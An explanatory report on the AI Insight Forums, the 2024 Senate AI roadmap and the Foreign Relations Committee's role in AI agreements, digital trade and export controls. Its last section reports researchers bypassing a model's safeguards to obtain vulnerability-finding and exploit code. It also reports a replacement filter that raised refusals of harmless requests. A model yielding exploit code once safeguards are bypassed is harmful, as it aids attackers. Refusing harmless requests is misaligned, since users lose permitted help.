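# Senate Foreign Relations Committee members in the AI Insight Forums and the 2024 Senate AI roadmap

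## The forums, the working group and the Foreign Relations Committee

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed meetings on artificial intelligence that four United States senators hosted between 13 September and 6 December 2023. The hosts were Democrats Chuck Schumer of New York, then the majority leader, and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. More than 150 invited experts took part. On 15 May 2024 the four senators, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page policy roadmap that recommends topics for legislation to the Senate's committees. It is not a bill and has no legal force.

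Some of the roadmap's recommendations concern other countries: agreements with allies, joint research, digital trade, and controls on the export of chips and AI systems. The Foreign Relations Committee, which considers treaties and oversees the State Department, handles most of the Senate's work on relations with other countries. Young was the only one of the four hosts who sat on that committee during the forums and when the roadmap appeared.

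### How the forums came about

Schumer promised bipartisan AI legislation in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* reports that Young, Rounds and Heinrich had already agreed to help when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came to Congress on 16 May to ask for regulation. The four senators met in Schumer's office the next day and almost weekly after that. On 6 June they wrote to their colleagues announcing three senators-only briefings, as Nextgov reported in *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023). The third was the first classified briefing on AI for the whole Senate.

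Schumer announced the forums on 21 June at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He argued in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework* that hearings were essential but would not be enough, because AI was changing fast and Congress had little earlier legislation to build on. Axios (2023) reported a blunter version of the argument, that hearings were too slow and the wrong format for the subject. In the roadmap, the four senators added a reason more relevant to foreign policy: AI does not fall neatly within any single committee's jurisdiction. A bill on AI agreements with allies could concern three or four committees, none of which would be required to act first.

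The forums took no power away from the committees. According to Ambrose (2023), who covers science policy for the American Institute of Physics, Schumer planned them to supplement committee work, and committee chairs would still have to propose the bills. Senator Young's office promised in *Young, Colleagues Host First “AI Insight Forum” with Tech Leaders* (2023) that the "committees of jurisdiction", to which the Senate sends bills on a given subject, would stay in charge.

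The hosts moderated the forums while experts argued with one another, whereas at an ordinary hearing senators each question witnesses in public for a few minutes. The hosts invited every senator and relevant staff but kept the press out. The fullest outside record is *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023), which the reporter Gabby Miller kept for Tech Policy Press. She put attendance at the first forum at more than 65 senators, who were not allowed to ask questions. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law. Participants' written statements and Schumer's prepared remarks are public, but for the discussion itself outsiders depend on official summaries and what attendees told reporters.

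Later forums were shorter and drew fewer senators. The first lasted all day and the second three hours, and by November the hosts were holding two in a day. The hosts shared the moderating. Young and Schumer led the hour on privacy at the sixth forum, according to Schumer's prepared text, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement Sixth AI Insight Forum* (2023). At the eighth, on long-term risks, Young followed Schumer in the part about what could go wrong. Miller lists two senators besides the hosts at the eighth forum and five at the ninth.

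### Young and his committee colleagues

Before joining the group, Young was Schumer's chief Republican negotiator on the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip manufacturing. Bloomberg Government attributed that law to the wish to stay technologically ahead of China. A technology industry lobbyist credited Young with securing the bill's science and technology investments late in the negotiations. He had cosponsored an AI bill in 2017, and around the same time he learned about AI in warfare from the commandant of the Marine Corps, in which he once served. By 2023 he was talking about biological danger, and said one of the scariest things he had learned was that AI might help someone make a "superbug".

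After the first forum, Young said that Congress should look for AI-specific vulnerabilities that existing law does not address, and avoid regulating so heavily that the country loses AI's benefits. In that statement he named national security as one of the benefits but did not mention diplomacy, allies or his seat on Foreign Relations. In late November he told an Axios interviewer that he had expected the forums to produce more disagreement over the role of government.

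His two roles had no formal connection. He could help choose topics and steer discussion as a forum host, and as a member of Foreign Relations he could question officials and vote on bills and treaties before they reached the full Senate. The committee held its own AI hearing that November. He did not lead the committee and could not speak for it at the forums. According to Wikiwand's *United States Senate Committee on Foreign Relations*, Bob Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, chaired it until he stepped down in 2023 over federal corruption charges. Ben Cardin of Maryland succeeded him, and Jim Risch of Idaho was the senior Republican.

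Young's service on the Foreign Relations Committee ended with that Congress. The Republican committee lists of January 2025, in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 16*, place him on Intelligence, Finance, Commerce and Small Business, and Rounds on Intelligence. The Democratic lists, in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 17*, place Heinrich on Intelligence as a member and Schumer ex officio. Since early 2025, all four senators who wrote the roadmap have therefore had a place on Intelligence, and none has had one on Foreign Relations.

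The attendance record for the committee's other members is incomplete. The fifth and sixth forums, on elections, privacy and liability, took place on 8 November. Miller's lists for that day include three of the committee's Democrats: Cory Booker of New Jersey, Jeff Merkley of Oregon and Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, whose first name the tracker gives as Cynthia. Each attended at least part of one session, but it is unclear which one. Young is the only committee member Miller records on 29 November and 6 December, when the last three forums took place. She gives only a few names for the second forum, none of them from Foreign Relations, and no list of visiting senators for the third and fourth.

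The largest gap in the attendance record is the first forum. About two thirds of the Senate attended, so several members of Foreign Relations were very probably there, but Miller has no full list of names. Her tracker does not include Cardin, Risch or Chris Murphy of Connecticut, whom Fox News listed among the committee's Democrats in late 2024. It is unknown whether any of the three attended.

Besides attending the forums, Booker had joined Heinrich, Young and Rounds before the August 2023 recess in introducing the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers shared computing power and data. The roadmap calls for the Senate to pass it. Two Republicans then on the committee, Mitt Romney and Marco Rubio, took positions on AI outside the forums.

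### The ninth forum

The last forum, held on the afternoon of 6 December 2023, covered national security and was the closest to the Foreign Relations Committee's concerns. Schumer led the opening discussion, on innovation and competition with the Chinese government, and the other three hosts each moderated a section. The agenda in Schumer's prepared text, *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks Ninth AI Insight Forum* (2023), includes intelligence analysis, cyber operations, drones, fighter jets and how the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies should buy AI.

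The roadmap lists 21 participants for the ninth forum. Nine came from business, most of them from firms that sell to the military or the intelligence agencies, such as Palantir, Anduril, Shield AI, Scale AI and Booz Allen Hamilton. The roadmap lists one of the nine, Teresa Carlson, as president of the logistics company Flexport, while *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, lists her as an adviser to an investment firm. A tenth participant, Eric Fanning, ran the aerospace industry's trade association. Five worked at think tanks or research centres, among them Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense. Two came from civil liberties groups and one from a trade union. The last three were a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, a retired colonel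 who writes books, and Rob Portman, a former Republican senator who had founded the Senate's AI caucus with Heinrich. No participant was listed as affiliated with the State Department or a foreign government. Miller judged this forum perhaps the least balanced of the nine forums.

According to the official summary of the ninth forum, participants agreed that the United States must stay ahead of its adversaries in AI and that this would take heavy investment in research, development and deployment. Schumer drew much the same conclusions in his prepared text, *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks Ninth AI Insight Forum* (2023), adding that China was the only country able to compete. The summary records no disagreement, whereas the summary of the eighth forum, held that morning, records wide differences over catastrophic risk.

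Patel (2023), in *Statement of Faiza Patel*, wrote on behalf of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, that it had found little public evidence that many security agencies' AI tools work and considerable evidence of risk to privacy and civil rights. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union objected to a "two-tiered approach", with firm safeguards for most of government and broad exemptions for defence and intelligence. In an email to Miller, he urged Congress to fill the gap before flawed systems became entrenched. Tseng (2023), president of the defence company Shield AI, asked instead for regulatory waivers for national security AI and stable funding in *Brandon Tseng’s statement for U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum*. When industry participants called for "big bets" on the technology, Matthew Biggs, the union president, answered that billions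 in public money needed strict oversight. Flournoy told Miller that nobody in the room wanted to adopt AI carelessly and that they discussed how to expand its use quickly and responsibly.

The public accounts of the discussion do not mention diplomacy. It is absent from Schumer's prepared remarks, the official summary and Miller's list of topics, although participants did discuss AI in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The summary comes closest in a passage about making sure that adversaries do not write the "rules of the road" for AI, but it then calls for the Defense Department to have enough AI and make full use of it, not for negotiation or work in international bodies. Because the session was closed, somebody may have raised agreements with other countries, but if so, the hosts did not include the subject among the main points.

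### What kind of document the roadmap is

The working group presented the roadmap as a set of "areas of consensus" that deserved bipartisan consideration in that Congress "and beyond", and warned that it was not exhaustive. Its most common wording is that the group "encourages the relevant committees" to "develop legislation", "consider" it, explore a question, review a report or work out a framework. A committee could satisfy many of these requests without voting on a bill. The group took the document's best-known figure, a target of at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research, from an earlier national commission.

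The roadmap never names the Foreign Relations Committee or the State Department, and the word "treaty" does not occur in it. The only Senate committee it names is Appropriations, which controls annual spending, so Foreign Relations is not singled out; Armed Services and Intelligence are missing too. The State Department's absence is harder to explain as a matter of style, because the national security section names the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Justice. On agreements with allies, the roadmap refers only to "the relevant federal agencies".

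Much of that section has little to do with diplomacy. It recommends better career paths for AI specialists in the military and the intelligence agencies, faster security clearances, and more use of AI in American cyber operations. It also recommends that committees consider whether to write parts of the Defense Department's policy on fully autonomous lethal weapons into law, or to require notice when the department develops or deploys such weapons. It encourages intelligence, defence and energy officials to work with AI companies to prevent models from leaking or reconstructing classified information. Other topics include AI for managing space debris, the rising energy demand of AI systems, and data analysis to help police stop the flow of fentanyl.

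### Which committee handles what

The phrase "relevant committees" doesn't specify which committees should act, and the international items seldom fall to just one. Under the Senate's standing rules, treaties and executive agreements go to Foreign Relations, except for reciprocal trade agreements, which go to Finance. The Commerce Department runs most export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but in the Senate they belong to the Banking Committee, not the Commerce Committee.

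Senators sit on several committees, so a member of Foreign Relations may vote on these subjects in another committee. The January 2025 lists in the Congressional Record, which name 22 senators to Foreign Relations, show how far the memberships overlap.

| Committee | Its part of the subject | Foreign Relations members also on it, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Export controls | Hagerty, McCormick, Ricketts, Van Hollen |
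| Finance | Trade agreements and tariffs | Barrasso, Cornyn, Daines |
| Armed Services | Defense Department, military research | Duckworth, Kaine, Rosen, Rick Scott, Shaheen |
| Intelligence | Intelligence agencies | Cornyn, Risch |
| Commerce | Civilian science and technology policy | Cruz, Curtis, Duckworth, Rosen, Schatz |
| Appropriations | Annual funding | Coons, Hagerty, Merkley, Murphy, Schatz, Shaheen, Van Hollen |

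Foreign Relations overlaps most with Appropriations, which decides whether to fund diplomatic work on AI. It overlaps little with Finance and Intelligence, and in January 2025 no Democrat from Foreign Relations had a seat on either. Young, by contrast, sits on Finance, which handles the trade side of the roadmap, but no longer on Foreign Relations, so he votes on treaties only when they reach the full Senate.

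All of this will change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate after winning the November 2026 elections. They will hold 56 seats, and Schumer will again be majority leader. His leadership team, announced on 3 December, includes Heinrich, Booker and Murphy (Senate Democratic Caucus, *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress*, 2026). Young and Rounds will be in the minority.

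Risch has chaired Foreign Relations since January 2025, with Shaheen as the senior Democrat. Shaheen did not run for re-election, and Chris Coons of Delaware is set to take the chair, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026). Seniority is usually the main factor in choosing a chair, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*, and Coons ranked next after Shaheen on the 2025 list. He is already the senior Democrat on the committee's subcommittee for East Asia, the Pacific and international cybersecurity policy, according to Surf Wiki. It is not clear that Coons attended any of the forums, but participants at the seventh argued over his draft NO FAKES Act, which would protect people against AI copies of their voice and likeness. Miller does not list him among the senators who came that day.

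## Agreements, research partnerships and digital trade with allies

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group made five recommendations about cooperation with other countries. It asked the executive branch to tell Congress about its AI memorandums of understanding, and it asked committees to ensure agencies have the authority to pursue AI agreements with allies. It also recommended international research institutes, joint AI development with Australia and Britain, and trade agreements that let data cross borders. The Foreign Relations Committee had discussed much of this six months earlier, at its hearing on 15 November 2023.

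### The committee's hearing

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee transcript *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024) lists eleven senators as present. Ben Cardin, the chairman, joked that senators were earning "continuing Senate credits" for attending the AI conferences Young had helped set up, so he had probably been to at least one forum or briefing. John Barrasso of Wyoming mentioned talks that a number of senators had held with Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. He may have meant the first forum, which both men attended, but he did not name the occasion.

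Cardin wanted the State Department to lead international work on AI. He said discussion so far had centred on the military and the private sector, and that AI "cannot be left to generals without diplomats". He also wanted something firmer than voluntary promises, and reminded the witnesses that Congress had sometimes forced administrations to impose sanctions. Jim Risch, the senior Republican, wanted the department to set standards and do research with allies while guarding technologies China might steal. He also wanted diplomats who could use data in their daily work. He doubted that governments that break international rules in public would follow them in a closed laboratory.

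Nathaniel Fick, who led the department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, defended the voluntary approach as quick and unlikely to slow innovation. He pointed out that the G7 countries had just based an international code of conduct for developers on the AI companies' promises. Cardin wanted an enforcement mechanism and asked what would restrain governments that ignored such codes. Fick instead named faster American innovation, export controls on advanced chips, and a coalition broad enough to isolate offenders. He conceded that controlling access to software was "somewhere between very difficult and impossible".

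Fick also criticized the European Union's AI Act. He said the EU had drafted it before ChatGPT existed, and that the draft would hinder police cooperation and deter people from starting AI businesses in Europe. He had made that case to President Macron in France the week before. He thought Britain leaned strongly towards the American model.

Matthew Graviss, the department's chief data and AI officer, described the department's own use of AI. At the 2022 climate summit, a data scientist in the American delegation modelled the effects of other countries' proposals during the negotiations. A machine learning system that helps decide which diplomatic cables to declassify was more than 97 percent accurate in the department's tests, and over 60 percent faster than manual review alone. Graviss argued that such work strengthened American diplomacy by setting an example, but his figures show only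 savings inside the department and are not evidence that other governments would follow.

Young asked whether the department meant to align countries' AI policies through existing bodies, special conventions or bilateral agreements. Fick preferred existing organisations to a new alliance of "techno democracies", which would need its own secretariat and meetings. Young established that the department had not settled on a format or participants. He asked it to tell the committee whom it would convene, when, and with what agenda, and hoped this would happen in the first half of 2024. The roadmap later made a similar request for timely updates on AI memorandums, but no public record shows which of the four senators wrote that request.

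### What Congress approves and what it is told

An American commitment on AI can take one of three legal forms.

| Form | Legally binding? | Who approves it | What Congress must receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Yes | Two thirds of the senators present; the president then ratifies | The text, for a Senate vote |
| Executive agreement | Yes | The president, relying on a statute, an earlier treaty or constitutional powers | The text and its legal basis |
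| Non-binding instrument, including most memorandums of understanding | No | The president or an agency | The text and its legal basis, if the instrument "qualifies" |

The State Department's rules, set out in eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), classify a document mainly by whether the parties intend to be legally bound, not by its title. Precise commitments suggest that they do, and vague ones suggest that they do not. A memorandum of understanding can therefore be binding, although governments usually choose that name because they want to avoid legal obligations.

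The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally covered only binding agreements, which the Secretary of State had to send to Congress within 60 days of their taking effect. Congress extended the act to non-binding instruments in December 2022. In an explanation printed in the Congressional Record (2022), the Foreign Relations Committee called the old system "long-outdated".

According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, updated in September 2026, the Secretary of State must send Congress the texts of the international agreements and qualifying non-binding instruments that the government signed the previous month, with the legal authority for each. They go to the party leaders in both chambers, the Foreign Relations Committee and its House counterpart. The State Department must publish most of them within 120 days of their taking effect.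 A non-binding instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee writes to the Secretary about it.

The roadmap's request to share AI memorandums thus partly duplicated existing law. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2023, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. As majority leader, Schumer was entitled to the monthly reports. But the act has gaps that matter for AI. It exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The State Department's rules also leave out most non-binding documents from groups such as the G20 if they become public within 30 days. The duty to notify Congress begins only when officials have finished an instrument, so it would not have given Young the advance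 notice he wanted. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had warned in its report on the amendments that notification "does not replace consultation with Congress".

The department has not fully complied. It reported 311 agreements and instruments between October 2023 and March 2025, according to Lawfare, a national security publication that rated its performance as poor. Lawfare is not neutral, because its publisher is suing the department over late and missing texts. But GAO made seven recommendations in June 2026, including more timely and complete reporting. On 31 August a federal court rejected most of the department's arguments for dismissing the lawsuit.

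The power to request a text by letter has worked better. In April 2025 Jeanne Shaheen, the committee's senior Democrat, used it to ask for the text of the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States. The Secretary included the diplomatic notes in his next monthly report. Shaheen was in the minority, but she did not need a vote to make the request. A committee leader could request the text of an AI memorandum in the same way.

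The effect of the roadmap's recommendation on agencies' authority is less clear. The Congressional Research Service found that the department cited only the president's constitutional power to conduct diplomacy for every non-binding instrument it had reported through July 2026. One of those instruments was a multilateral understanding on the military use of AI, so in the executive's view it needs no new law to sign another. For binding agreements, the department relies mostly on statutes, some of which do not mention agreements. Congress could expressly authorise binding agreements on AI, or require its own approval before they take effect.

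The department did not ask for such a law. When Cardin asked in writing whether it needed more resources or authorities, Fick requested staff, money and a dedicated foreign aid fund for cyber and digital technology. Congress authorised such a fund in December 2023, in the State Department authorisation act passed as part of the annual defence bill. The authorisation was useful for AI diplomacy, but it came five months before the roadmap and did not settle which agreements agencies may make.

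### Two agreements with allies

The United States and Britain agreed to their memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) describes a partnership between the two countries' AI safety institutes. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes plans that include joint research, safety evaluations, information sharing and staff exchanges. The Senate had no vote on the memorandum.

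The memorandum looks like one that Congress should have received. Under the eCFR rules, new initiatives with another country and public or congressional interest weigh in favor of reporting, and even a technical instrument can qualify. If the Commerce Department agreed, it had 15 days to send the text to the State Department, and Foreign Relations would then have received an agreement made by a department it does not oversee. If Commerce decided otherwise, a letter from Cardin or Risch would still have made the memorandum reportable.

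Both institutes changed their names in 2025, Britain's to the AI Security Institute and the American one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Technology Prosperity Deal, a broader non-binding memorandum signed in September 2025, called for them to keep working together. The United States paused the deal that December during a trade dispute. It had signed the deal without a vote in Congress and could pause it without consulting Congress.

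The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence two days after the roadmap appeared. The binding treaty commits governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but leaves them some choice in how to address risks from private companies. The United States is not a member of the council, but it took part in the negotiations and signed the treaty on 5 September 2024.

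The United States had signed the convention but not ratified it by the end of 2025, so the convention was not binding on it. If a president sent it to the Senate as a treaty, it would go to the Foreign Relations Committee and then need a two-thirds vote. The Senate approved the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime that way in 2006. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to establish central control over AI. He was not speaking about this convention, but his position makes it unlikely that the administration will seek ratification soon.

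### Research institutes and AUKUS

The roadmap encourages committees to write legislation to set up or join AI research institutes with like-minded countries, with due attention to research security and intellectual property. Risch had asked for much the same combination at the hearing. Cooperation and security are in tension because a shared institute gives more people access to valuable work. Fick told Barrasso that Chinese theft of intellectual property had weakened the American economy for decades, and that the most advanced AI systems now faced a real security threat. The roadmap does not specify how an institute should protect its research or which countries it should admit.

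The executive branch moved faster than Congress, hosting the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The network, with members in Europe, Asia, Africa and North America, coordinates the work of national institutes but has no shared laboratory, so it falls short of the roadmap's idea. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which Young cosponsored, would have directed officials to form coalitions with allied governments on AI research and standards. The roadmap cites that bill, but only for its prize competitions. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

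AUKUS is a defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. Its first pillar is a plan to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and its second, Pillar 2, covers joint development of technologies such as AI, quantum devices and undersea systems. The roadmap recommends using Pillar 2's "unique authorities", as appropriate, to develop AI with the two allies. This recommendation is in a list of defence priorities for any emergency spending on AI, so it concerns Appropriations as well as the committees that oversee the partnership.

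Foreign Relations had a stronger claim to jurisdiction over AUKUS than the roadmap suggests. Tim Kaine, who also sits on Armed Services, told the hearing that the administration had expected its AUKUS legislation to go to Armed Services until he explained that it belonged to Foreign Relations. When he asked Fick what the three countries could do together on AI, Fick described useful infrastructure for AI rather than a joint AI system. He said undersea cables linking Australia, the United States and Pacific islands might later support data centres and secure cloud services. Kaine also wanted the three countries to align their AI regulation, and Fick replied that they already agreed, since Australia had endorsed the communiqué of Britain's AI safety summit two weeks earlier.

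The main legal change since the hearing concerns arms exports, which the State Department licenses. In December 2023 Congress told the department to exempt Australia and Britain from many licence requirements once it judged their export controls comparable to American ones. The exemption took effect on 1 September 2024 and lets approved companies share much military technology without a licence, though some items are still excluded. This makes joint work on military AI easier, but the exemption does not fund any projects, and Congress passed the law before the roadmap appeared.

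### The dispute over digital trade

On 25 October 2023, during World Trade Organization (WTO) talks on electronic commerce, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) withdrew support for several proposals the United States had long backed. The proposals would have protected the flow of data across borders and limited laws that force companies to store data locally. They would also have stopped governments from demanding a company's source code as a condition of doing business and from discriminating against foreign digital products such as apps and films.

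At the hearing three weeks later, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Fick whether USTR had consulted him about the decision, and Fick answered that he had read about it in the press. International Trade Today's *Anger Continues in Congress Over New US Position at WTO* (2023) reports that eight Republican senators complained that officials had told congressional staff only days before the decision that the policy had not changed. USTR replied that it had held extensive briefings and had mentioned a possible change. Chris Coons later asked the State Department in writing whether the decision reflected agreement across the government. The department restated its support for the "trusted free flow of data" and for governments' freedom to regulate, but did not answer the question.

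Van Hollen asked to add a letter to President Biden to the hearing record. The printed letter is dated 30 November, so he must have supplied it, or at least the final version, after the hearing. Senator Capito's office (2023) published the text. Thirty-two senators signed the letter, 17 of them Republicans. The signers included nine of the 21 Foreign Relations members, among them Cardin, Risch, Coons and Young. Schumer, Heinrich and Rounds did not sign.

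The signatories argued that USTR's retreat "creates a policy vacuum that China and Russia will fill". Both countries were taking part in the talks and, in the senators' view, promoting censorship and surveillance. The senators also argued that a large company can afford a data centre in every country that demands one, but a small company may have to accept a risky joint venture or stay out of the market. They asked Biden to consult Congress, other agencies and the public before changing the American position.

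The roadmap uses almost the same words, asking the executive branch not to leave a "policy vacuum that China and Russia will fill". Its three aims for trade agreements are free flow of information, protection against forced transfer of technology, and open markets for digital goods. All three match a sentence in Risch's news release about the letter, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *32 Bipartisan Senators Call on White House to Reverse Course*. Young is the obvious link between the texts because only he both signed the letter and co-wrote the roadmap, but the similar wording does not prove that he supplied it. The roadmap is milder in that it names neither USTR nor the WTO and treats the vacuum as something still to be avoided.

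Supporters of the withdrawal thought the proposed rules could limit Congress's ability to legislate. *Warren, Schakowsky Lead 10 Lawmakers Commending Biden Administration* (2023), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, describes a letter in which she and her cosigners warned that technology companies could use the rules to prevent scrutiny of their algorithms and source code for discrimination, and to send private data to countries without laws to protect it. Roll Call reported that some supporters wanted to delay trade commitments while Congress considered laws on privacy, AI and competition. In February 2024, 88 House members praised the administration for respecting the right to regulate, according to USTR's *88 House Members Applaud the Administration’s Approach to Digital Trade Policy* (2024).

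The 32 senators, however, wrote that the American proposals contained exceptions for privacy and security, and that regulators could still obtain source code for investigations. The disagreement is largely about whether these exceptions would survive a challenge from another government, and the senators cited no case in which such an exception had protected an AI law. The roadmap supports both open digital trade and giving regulators the information they need to enforce existing law against AI systems. A badly drafted rule on source code could make that enforcement harder.

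In July 2024 the sponsors of the WTO talks published an agreed text that lacked American support and left out the disputed rules on data flows and source code. The Trump administration has since preferred to negotiate with countries one at a time. The trade agreements it signed with Malaysia and Cambodia in October 2025 include promises on digital trade and data transfers. They restore part of what the 32 senators wanted, but not the rules shared by many countries that the senators thought would counter China and Russia.

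### Exporting American AI

The Trump administration has also put more weight on selling AI to allies than on writing shared rules with them. A July 2025 executive order created a programme at the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and the Secretary of State leads the body that coordinates diplomatic and financial support. The roadmap has no equivalent programme, although its call for open markets is consistent with promoting exports.

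The State Department has a larger role here than the roadmap gave it. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on secure supply chains for AI, with partners including Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia. Pax Silica is closer to the purpose-built group of technology allies that Fick argued against in 2023 than to the existing organisations he preferred. It did not need Senate approval, so the Foreign Relations Committee's influence over such arrangements depends on hearings, funding and its right to demand the texts.

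## Export controls, chip security and classified AI

Four of the roadmap's recommendations aim to keep advanced AI from adversaries, in practice mostly China. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wanted more money and staff, and better software, for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It encouraged committees to investigate whether BIS needs new powers over AI and whether on-chip security mechanisms are feasible for high-end AI chips. It also wanted a framework for deciding "when, or if" to control exports of powerful AI systems, and another for deciding when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's possession that the government should treat it as classified.

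The Banking Committee has jurisdiction over export controls, so Foreign Relations has less formal power here than over agreements with allies. But Foreign Relations oversees the State Department, which reviews applications for Commerce Department export licences along with the departments of Defense and Energy. Many controls also fail unless diplomats persuade allies to adopt similar ones.

### Controlling a chip, controlling a model, classifying a model

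AI chips are physical goods, and export controls on them work much like those on other sensitive products. A company that wants to ship chips to a listed country or buyer needs a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security can refuse. American customers can buy the same chips without one. The weak point is smuggling, because a buyer in a permitted country can resell the chips to someone in China.

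On-chip security mechanisms could make smuggling harder. In one design, a server at a known location sends the chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a key that only it holds. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a prompt answer proves that the chip is near the server. A slow answer suggests that the chip is far away but doesn't prove it, because network traffic also causes delays. A more intrusive mechanism could switch a chip off remotely, but hackers could target it, and foreign customers might buy elsewhere to avoid it.

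A model is harder to control because it can cross a border in two ways. A company can send someone the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can then run it. Or the company can keep the weights in an American data centre and let customers use the model over the internet, as the leading American developers mostly do. Controlling the transfer of weights resembles ordinary controls on software, while controlling remote access means deciding who may use a service.

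Classification would go further than either. Most classified information is secret because an official decided to classify it, and it must belong to the government or be under its control. But Congress defined Restricted Data by subject in the Atomic Energy Act, including the design of nuclear weapons and the production of material for them. Anything within that definition is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out without government help.

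| | Chip control | Model control | Classified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Shipments of hardware to certain countries and buyers | Sending weights abroad, or foreigners' use of the model | All access by people without clearance and a need to know |
| Who decides | BIS, usually after review by State, Defense and Energy | BIS, under the same export law | Congress would define the category and an agency would apply it |
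| Whom it binds | Exporters and resellers | The developer, and through it foreign users and staff | Everyone, including American developers and customers |

Under a law like the one for Restricted Data, a company could finish training a model and find that it may not sell it, publish it or show it to most of its own engineers. The nuclear law covers a recognisable subject, but an AI law would have to define its scope by capability, which developers often discover only by testing a finished model. It would also invite free speech challenges. In 1979 the government won a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Congress has not passed a law of this kind for AI.

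### Money and enforcement at BIS

The funding recommendation has come closest to becoming government policy. S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS is seeking $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, based on a July 2026 budget hearing before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls in the House.

More funding may not lead the Bureau of Industry and Security to act more. The bureau had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, asked why the bureau had not acted on a letter from four committee chairmen about high-risk sectors such as chipmaking equipment. Another Republican asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, answered that he did not think more regulation meant more national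 security.

The Senate also passed a bill on 20 May 2026 to reward and protect whistleblowers who report export violations to BIS, according to the unofficial tracker Congress Docket (*Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025). The bill then went to the House.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In October 2026 the Trump administration still had not published its framework for reviewing frontier models before release. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework did not yet exist in June, when the Commerce Department first used export controls against an AI company's models.

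On 2 June President Trump ordered agencies to create a process through which developers could give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence.

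Three days later, Anthropic received a directive suspending access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The directive also covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

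The department had sent an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence the published rules do not require. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* traces the letter's legal basis to a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Kessler told the House hearing that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that there had been no interagency review. The State Department therefore had no guaranteed part in the decision, and the Foreign Relations Committee had no guaranteed indirect influence through it.

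The two sides gave different accounts of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order kept little from China that it did not already have. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

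On 26 June the government let selected American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

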